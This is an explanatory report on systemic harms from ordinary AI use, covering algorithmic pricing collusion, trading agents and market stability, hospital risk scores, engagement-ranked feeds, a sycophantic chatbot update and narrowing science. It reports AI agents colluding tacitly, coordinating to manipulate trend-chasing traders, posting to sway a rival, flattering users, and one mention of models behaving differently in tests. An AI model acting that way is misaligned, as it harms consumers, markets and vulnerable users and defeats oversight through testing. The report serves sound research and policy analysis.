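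*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents pursuing a business goal can be less aligned than single agents. If groups also get more work done, companies will have a reason to use them despite the extra risk.

### From possible to likely

The mechanisms can strengthen one another. In the example of the 1,000 banks, uncorrelated errors and a loop gain of 0.5 would produce a typical total effect of about 0.06. With a correlation of 0.1 and a gain of 0.9, the effect would be about 3.2, or 50 times as large, even though each bank's own judgement would be just as accurate as before.

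None of this evidence shows how likely a catastrophe is. The calculations depend on numbers that nobody has measured for most real uses of AI. The correlations between models come mainly from forecasting questions and multiple-choice tests. Banks or hospitals might combine a model's advice with their own information, which would make their decisions less alike. The agent experiments are simulations whose designers chose the rules, often to make a particular failure possible.

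Many feedback loops reduce a shock instead of amplifying it. People avoid a crowded park, for example, and investors buy shares that look cheap. These responses keep most small problems from growing, but the formula s/(1 − g) leaves them out unless the estimate of g includes them. They can also weaken under stress, as they did in August 2007, when firms that normally bought from anxious sellers pulled back.

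## Could AI trading and pricing agents destabilise markets without anyone intending it?

The fund's selling program in 2010 followed a rule that a person had written, which was to sell at 9 per cent of trading volume. A learning agent is given a goal, usually profit, and learns by trial and error how to reach it. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, argues that this is what AI adds to automated trading, and that the agents develop strategies that the people who deploy them would not have imagined.

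This makes side effects harder to check for in advance. Goldstein adds that testing one agent alone is not enough, because each agent learns from a market that includes other agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people may be unable to express an agent's decision rule in human concepts, which would make market prices harder to interpret.

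Agents that learn not to compete mostly make a market more expensive for everyone else. Destabilising a market takes something more, such as agents profiting from inflating a bubble or all selling at the same time.

### Sellers that learn not to undercut each other

Much of the research uses Q-learning, a simple kind of trial-and-error learning. The agent keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, which estimates how much profit that action will eventually bring. After every round it updates one of these numbers:

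new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and δ, slightly below 1, is the weight on future profit. Early on, the agent often picks actions at random to see what happens. Later it nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two AI pricing agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. The agents could observe past prices but could not communicate. On a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, the agents' profits typically ended up between 70 and 90. The figure was about 64 with three sellers and about 56 with four.

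Prices stayed high because cutting them was unprofitable. When the researchers forced one agent to lower its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Economists call this tacit collusion and the temporary price war a punishment, although nobody had programmed the agents to punish each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, treats tacit collusion as the leading concern about learning agents.

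Some economists had been sceptical. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, cites Ulrich Schwalbe's conclusion that such collusion seemed "far more difficult to achieve than legal scholars have often assumed". One reason for doubt was that Calvano and colleagues' agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle on stable strategies.

Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used agents that can choose any price rather than one from a short list, and found that they could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That would take nearly six years at one price change an hour, but about five weeks at one a minute. The result was not very reliable, however. The agents learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36 per cent of simulations.

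*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that very simple learning agents can fall into cycles that keep prices high without rewarding or punishing the other seller. This makes collusion harder to detect, because an investigator who looked for retaliation after a price cut might find none.

Agents built on language models can start with considerable business knowledge, so they need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that such agents quickly set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The researchers traced the high prices partly to the agents avoiding price wars. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the agents' instructions changed how far prices rose, so a shopkeeper could easily write an instruction that raises prices this way without suspecting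 it.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020) they identified likely users by looking for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as a jump in how often it changed them.

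Margins (the gap between pump price and wholesale cost) rose by about 9 per cent at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins did not change when only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent when both did.

The pattern suggests that competition weakened, because an innocent improvement in the software, such as predicting demand more accurately, should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors. The increase also took about a year to appear, which would fit programs that gradually learn. Still, the researchers could not see how the software worked, and a fixed rule such as matching the rival's price might have had a similar effect.

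This was a steady extra cost for drivers, but it did not make the petrol market unstable and was far from a catastrophe. It suggests that software that firms buy for an ordinary purpose can weaken competition in a real market, not only in simulations. As with the navigation services, a small trial, such as one station in each town, would have missed the effect.

### Traders that hold back

Financial markets differ from shops because traders compete over information as well as price. Suppose several speculators learn that a share is worth more than its current price. They make more in total if they all buy cautiously, because aggressive buying raises the price quickly and leaves each of them little profit. But any one of them would gain by buying aggressively while the others held back, so one might expect the caution to break down.

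In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this by replacing the speculators with Q-learning agents. Their simulated market also had a market maker who set prices, "noise traders" who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and long-term investors who did not react to news. Each agent received the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value, but had no information about who else was trading or how its profits arose.

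In a wide range of settings, the agents made more money than traders competing with each other would. They did this in two ways, depending mainly on how noisy prices were.

When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, a large price move was a good sign that someone had traded aggressively. The agents learned to trade cautiously after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones. An agent that traded aggressively before the others therefore gained once, then lost money while everyone competed. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence", because it closely resembles a strategy that fully rational traders might choose.

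In a noisy market this strategy fails, because a large price move could easily be chance. The agents often ended up trading cautiously anyway, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose an agent has correctly estimated that, while the others hold back, an aggressive trade earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 8. Then an unlucky burst of noise trading turns one aggressive trade into a loss of 20. If α is 0.5 and we ignore future profit, the agent's estimate for aggressive trading falls from 10 to −5. It now chooses cautious trades, and because it rarely experiments any more, it may never correct the estimate.

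Good luck has only a temporary effect. If the aggressive trade had earned 40, the estimate would have risen to 25, the agent would have kept trading aggressively, and ordinary results would soon have brought the estimate back towards 10. Bad luck, however, makes an agent give up aggressive trading permanently. When this happens to every agent, they all profit, although each could earn more by trading aggressively again. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

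Goldstein reports that collusion appeared at low and high levels of noise, but not at moderate levels. In both cases, other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price, and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew. Such a market is less able to absorb a large sale, which was the weakness that mattered in the flash crash. But Dou and colleagues did not test whether their markets would crash, so the link to instability is indirect.

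### Agents that plan ahead

In follow-up work, the same three researchers gave their agents the ability to plan, or to anticipate how an action now will change the situation later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with trend-chasing investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who would normally push a price back to its proper level but have limited money to do so.

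Suppose good news makes a share worth 110 instead of 100. The planning agents all buy at once and push the price to 115. Trend-chasers see the rise and buy too, taking it to 130. The agents then sell to them, and the price falls back to 110. These numbers are invented, but Dou and colleagues found this pattern when trend-chasing was strong. The agents learned to exaggerate a real change in value and profit from both the rise and the fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026), an account of the research by the business school where Dou and Goldstein work, describes this as coordination to manipulate trend-chasers.

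Coordination of this kind is harder than keeping prices high. Once a large bubble exists, each agent has a strong reason to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, it is hard to penalise an agent that did not cooperate. The agents still found trading rules, based on past price movements, that let them coordinate without communicating.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model trading agents, describes an experiment that produced manipulation by a different method. A trading agent controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social media feed. The agent learned to use the posts to influence another trader that followed the feed's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50 per cent.

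If human traders agreed to do any of this, it would be misuse, but the operator of a learning agent may have asked only for profit. In that case, as with the video recommendations, the label depends on what information the system has. A Q-learning agent's table contains only prices, asset values and its own results. A language model's training data almost certainly included material about market manipulation, so the same conduct by a language model would more likely count as misalignment.

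### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Herding means that many investors make the same choice at the same time. The evidence on whether AI agents herd seems contradictory, partly because researchers use the word for two different things. Investors may copy one another, or they may act independently and still make the same choice because they reason alike from the same information.

The results on copying are fairly reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, used four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon to repeat a 2009 laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset of uncertain value. Each trader gets a private signal about whether the value is high or low and can see how others have traded.

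The models traded on their private signals 61 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. About 20 per cent of human decisions were part of information cascades, in which traders follow other people's actions instead of their own information. For the models the share was 0 to 9 per cent, and in those cases they traded against the trend. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

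The models ignored other people's trades too often. Those trades can reveal what people know, so following them is sometimes profitable. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models did follow others where this was the best choice, though still not readily. A bank would probably give its own agents similar guidance, so the basic experiment's figures may understate herding in practice. The models tested are also old by now.

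In another variation, the researchers changed the colours of the private signals, which had been neutral in the original experiment. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models did about as well as before. When the colours were swapped, the models made very few rational decisions. This error came from an association in their training data, not from following the crowd. If many firms' agents had the same association, they could all make the same mistake on the same day.

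The experiment is least informative about real markets when it comes to herding, because its traders receive separate signals, whereas thousands of agents in a real market might read the same announcement using the same model. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that their definition of herding is narrower than the one behind a 2024 warning from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The FSB was concerned that widespread use of AI would make firms' methods more alike and markets more correlated.

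Evidence for that concern is growing. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists studies in which language models' forecasts of share prices moved together, and in which giving agents the same instructions concentrated their trades. In another study, agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and more capable models behaved more alike. Ten AI forecasters in a prediction market provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. By the formula given earlier, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68 between their errors.

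*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also reports its own experiment, which fed language models' recorded trading decisions into a simulated market to find how many agents it took for their correlated decisions to cause a crash. With fewer agents, markets could look healthy.

Agents have also copied one another in simulations of whole markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimism spread from agent to agent and became a self-fulfilling bubble. Hansen and Lee's agents had no comparable way to persuade one another.

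The damage may depend on the type of trader. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of agent and ran a pilot on hourly cryptocurrency prices. Agents that followed the herd had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulative agents had the fewest and most persistent. Because Zheng built the herd-followers to follow, the experiment tests the effects of herding, not how often AI agents would do it.

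### How the Bank of England's view changed

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech about "deep trading agents", AI systems that trade with some independence and that human traders may not fully understand. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that they might amplify shocks or collude in ways that escape detection.

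In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he still named herding as a potential risk and thought the Bank's job was to monitor how the technology spread.

The same parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April 2026, saying it was running scenario analysis and simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding.

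In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She warned that agents that responded alike to the same triggers could "amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drifted away from the original ones. She also raised the possibility of market-wide limits on AI trading.

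The Bank is doing part of the testing in a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, and find out what makes their behaviour correlated and whether they amplify stress. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026. Until results appear, the Bank's public warnings rest mostly on reasoning and on other people's experiments.

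Hall returned to the subject in November, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

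Hall's warnings in 2024 and 2026 were much alike, and his statement between them was about the risk at that moment. The Bank mainly changed its view of how soon the risk might arrive. Breeden said AI capabilities appeared to have accelerated even compared with six months earlier.

The FSB's October document sets out 12 sound practices to help financial institutions manage the risks of AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Guidance for individual firms is less likely to help when each bank's agent behaves sensibly but they all behave alike.

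### The fall in AI company shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Bank of England's explanation was that investors repeatedly changed their minds about how much these companies would earn, partly because they were unsure how fast data centres would be built and how much of the investment would pay off. Human investors can produce such swings without AI, so the fall alone does not show that AI traders were destabilising markets.

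Much official concern about AI and finance is about this investment. In August, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) summarises the worries of the FSB and two North American regulators as stretched share valuations, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks, none of which requires an AI agent to place a trade.

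Debt adds to the danger. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimated large technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. If those firms' earnings disappointed, lenders could lose money even in a market with only human traders. A fall in AI shares might also be a shock that AI traders amplify.

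### Outside the laboratory

How far the experiments apply to live markets is disputed. Goldstein considers them quite credible because an AI agent, unlike a human participant, doesn't distinguish a laboratory from a live market. This is true of a Q-learning table but less true of language models. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests.

A bigger difficulty is that the researchers design the simulated market, deciding how many speculators there are, how much money follows trends and whether a newcomer can enter. In a real market, a firm that noticed its rivals holding back could make money by trading aggressively, which might end the collusion. Frick's 36 per cent and the gap in the middle of Dou and colleagues' results show that collusion does not always appear even under favourable conditions, but it is now well established that it can appear without anyone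 planning it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, looked for herding by using public records to compare US investment funds whose advisers disclosed using AI with funds whose advisers did not. If AI made funds behave alike, the AI group's returns should have moved together more closely, but the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction and consistent with zero. In periods of market stress, the AI group's sales seemed to overlap more, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

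These results are weak evidence against herding, because an adviser that discloses AI use might use it to choose shares or only to summarise documents. The disclosures were also hard to classify. When Meng and Chen had a different AI model sort them by the same rule, its classifications agreed only weakly with the original ones.

There may also be little AI trading of the relevant kind to measure so far. Dou and colleagues point out that the US stock exchange Nasdaq has an approved order type that uses trial-and-error learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI. But traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because agents might go rogue. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but Breeden's account of current use agrees with it.

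None of the studies in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents, or recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a real market. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Meng and Chen suggest that supervisors would need to collect data on when each firm began using a model, where the model came from, which decisions it influenced, and when a person overruled it.

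## What harms has intended use caused outside finance?

Harm from ordinary use is better documented in health care, social media, chatbots and science than in finance, where no study has yet shown AI trading agents destabilising a live market. In those other fields, researchers could examine systems that millions of people already used.

### Patients ranked by cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

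*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. The researchers had access to the tool's inputs and scores and to the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

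At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

The gap arose because the software predicted how much patients would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care, so even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked them too low. Possible reasons they received less care include poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

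To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained three new versions of the software that differed only in what they predicted:

| What the software predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
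|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital that tested only how well each version found expensive patients would have chosen the first one.

The doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

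When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the tool as Impact Pro, from the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The day after the study appeared, New York regulators told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or else stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the software was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". A spokesperson also told the magazine Undark that the hospital had used it incorrectly.

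If the spokesperson was right, the hospital had used the software for something other than its intended purpose, and the case would not count as harm from intended use. But the approach was standard. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar ones. A year later, the health news site STAT found the same problem in several other hospital algorithms, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2020).

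This is therefore a good example of harm from intended use, though it might count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, because the software's data included diagnoses that could have predicted illness. An industry analyst also told Fierce Healthcare, in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that the tool followed fixed rules and was not AI.

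The study measured who was offered help but not what happened to those who missed out. Nobody knows how many of them became sicker or died as a result.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they want people to keep using their services. Their software predicts which posts a user is likely to click on, comment on or share, and puts those near the top of the feed. But people also react to posts they hate, so the software can promote those too.

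In 2014, Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech in Myanmar by offering stickers that users could post in reply to hateful content, with messages such as "Think before you share". Amnesty International reports that the ranking software counted the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying a post, and showed it to more users. Activists noticed that their replies were spreading the hateful posts.

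In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya.

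Much of that content came from people who meant harm. The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022) cites a *New York Times* investigation that found military personnel had turned Facebook into "a tool for ethnic cleansing". Myanmar is therefore a case of misuse in which a system's ordinary operation probably made the misuse more effective. Neither investigation could measure how much less violence there would have been if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order.

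Facebook staff had evidence of similar problems elsewhere. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that, according to an internal presentation from 2016, the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that drew comments and shares, hoping to encourage conversations between friends. According to internal documents that the newspaper described in 2021, a Polish political party told Facebook that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

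Experiments on users' political attitudes have produced less alarming results. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a test on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which researchers gave some consenting users a feed in reverse order of time. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes did not change, and neither did attitudes in related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

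One difficulty is that these users had already spent years with the algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Turning it off had no comparable effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook.

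X's algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was switched off. This may explain why switching off an algorithm has so little effect. But the shift on X was modest, and the researchers found no significant change in party identification or in hostility between the parties. The result depends on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023, so other platforms' algorithms might have a different effect or none.

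These experiments also leave out an effect that the Polish party described. Politicians and newspapers have reason to write differently when a company changes everyone's feed, but not when researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people. An experiment on individual users can therefore find almost no effect even if the algorithm has made posts across the platform angrier. An experiment on American voters also can't reveal much about a country where, in the UN chairman's words, "social media is Facebook".

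Ranking content for engagement is a good example of harm from intended use, but less so once managers learn of the side effects and keep using it anyway, as in the video company example.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs. ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

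OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses in several ways and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

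The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it trusted the favourable results over the testers' unease.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It gave the model new instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many people. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people the advice harmed.

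The update is a weaker example of harm from intended use than the hospital software. Users were talking to the chatbot normally, and nobody at OpenAI wanted it to encourage an eating disorder. But OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage flattery, and a language model has surely learned from its training data that such encouragement is harmful. This was probably misalignment by Shah and colleagues' definition.

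### How many users are in distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

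These figures estimate how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Any service with 800 million users will have many in crisis for other reasons, and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. In the US government's 2023 national survey, about 5 per cent of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the previous year.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would be in crisis in a given week without a chatbot. Among 800 million users, that is 800,000 people. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, another 80,000 would be in crisis, but someone who counted all 880,000 could not tell from the total how many the chatbot had affected, or which ones. It could also have reduced the risk for some users and raised it for others.

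In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not measure the effect of using one.

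The evidence that flattery itself does some harm is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Those who got flattering responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that trains its models on user ratings would reward the harmful behaviour.

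Unwillingness to apologise is much less serious than psychosis, and these experiments measured what people intended soon after a conversation, not what they did over months. The experiments show that flattering chatbots can affect users' judgement, but they can't be used to estimate how many serious crises chatbots cause.

### More papers on fewer topics

The harm in science is harder to see, because it consists partly of discoveries that nobody makes. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model, trained to classify papers by their titles and abstracts, to identify about 311,000 that used AI.

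Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. This gives ambitious young scientists good reason to use AI.

The researchers measured the range of topics by converting each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared equally large samples of AI papers and other papers. The AI papers covered a range 4.63 per cent narrower. Their range was also narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 smaller fields.

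Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best where there is plenty of data. A biologist will get results sooner by studying a well-recorded protein than a poorly understood one. Choosing the well-recorded protein is reasonable for one biologist, but if most do the same, the poorly understood proteins get less attention.

Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". Some of the papers that did not cite each other were very similar, which suggests that scientists sometimes repeated one another's work without knowing it.

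These results do not prove that AI has narrowed science as a whole. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, and if most of them were additional papers, research on other topics could have continued as before. The scientists who adopted AI may also have already been more productive, although the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Their data also come mostly from before large language models, which can help with subjects that have few measurements to analyse.

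Some narrowing of research could even be useful, since several teams working on the same problem can check each other's results. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that theory doesn't settle whether AI increases or reduces scientific creativity overall, because AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge but harder to search far from it.

If the narrowing of research topics is real, it is a nearly pure case of harm from intended use, because an investigator examining any one project would find nothing to correct. The evidence is weaker on the size of the harm, because we cannot tell how many discoveries are lost when the range of topics shrinks by 4.63 per cent.

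### Twice as many papers to review

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had a more visible problem with rising submissions. It received about 800 in each of the two years before STOC 2027, whose public list contained 1,665 in November 2026.

Each author gains from submitting another good paper, but volunteers have to check it. If every paper needs three reviews, the number of reviews the conference needed rose from 2,400 to about 5,000, while the number of people qualified to write them probably changed little. The extra work is an externality, as in the example of the town with 1,000 residents.

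The STOC 2027 programme committee expected trouble because, as it explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It limited each author to five submissions, made all submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. It did not ban AI, and for the previous edition STOC had offered authors automated feedback on their papers before submission.

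AI is a likely cause of the increase, but the number of submissions alone doesn't prove it. More people may have entered the field, competition for jobs may have increased, and authors may have submitted papers to STOC that they would normally have sent to other conferences. The new limit of five papers should reduce submissions, but the public list might attract more because it gives authors an early record that they were first to prove something. Some of the extra papers are no doubt good, and a large number of real results would also strain reviewers.

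Having too many papers at a conference is a small harm. It is a useful example because the committee noticed the problem early and could change its own rules, whereas no committee decides which topics the world's biologists study.

### Why some of the harms took years to find

In all these cases, people relied on a proxy that was easy to measure. Hospitals used cost as a proxy for need, Facebook used reactions for interest, OpenAI used a thumbs-up for a helpful answer, and science uses papers and citations for discoveries. Each proxy is defensible, but in each case the damage grew because so many people relied on the same one.

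How quickly people found each harm depended largely on where it was visible. A user could recognise the chatbot's flattery in a single conversation, and OpenAI reacted within days. The hospital software's bias appeared only when someone compared thousands of patients by race. Seeing that the range of research topics had narrowed required comparing millions of papers. Facebook's staff could see some effects of its ranking, but the public learned of them years later, largely through leaks.

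None of these cases shows ordinary use causing a catastrophe. The persecution of the Rohingya was a catastrophe for them, but soldiers carried it out deliberately, and nobody has been able to separate what Facebook's ranking contributed from what the soldiers did. The hospital software affected far more people, but the measured harm was that patients lost a chance of extra care, and changing what the software predicted removed most of the bias.

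## Could a sudden failure in ordinary use be catastrophic?

The harms in hospitals, social media and science were not catastrophic. Shah and colleagues think it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by an AI system could cause severe harm by itself. They argue that defences that can stop a deliberate attack should also stop an accident, which covers settings where people expect attackers. In industry and other settings where accidents are the main worry, they think safety engineering already works well. They also think there are few settings in which a small number of actions by someone who means no harm could do severe harm.

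They concede that severe harm is a very high bar, which partly explains why human mistakes rarely reach it. They also expect mistakes to become more harmful as AI systems take more actions in the world.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim about attackers is right when a defence limits the action. If a valve at a waterworks can't release more than a safe dose of chlorine, it protects equally well against a hacker and an AI agent's mistake. But many defences only check who is acting. Passwords and firewalls keep outsiders out, but they don't stop an agent that the waterworks has installed and given access.

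Safety engineering has a good record, but much of it comes from studying past failures, which is little help in preventing an event that must not happen even once. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. No nuclear war has started by accident in the roughly 80 years since 1945, but even if the risk had been 3.7 per cent a year throughout, there would have been a one in 20 chance of getting through those years without one.

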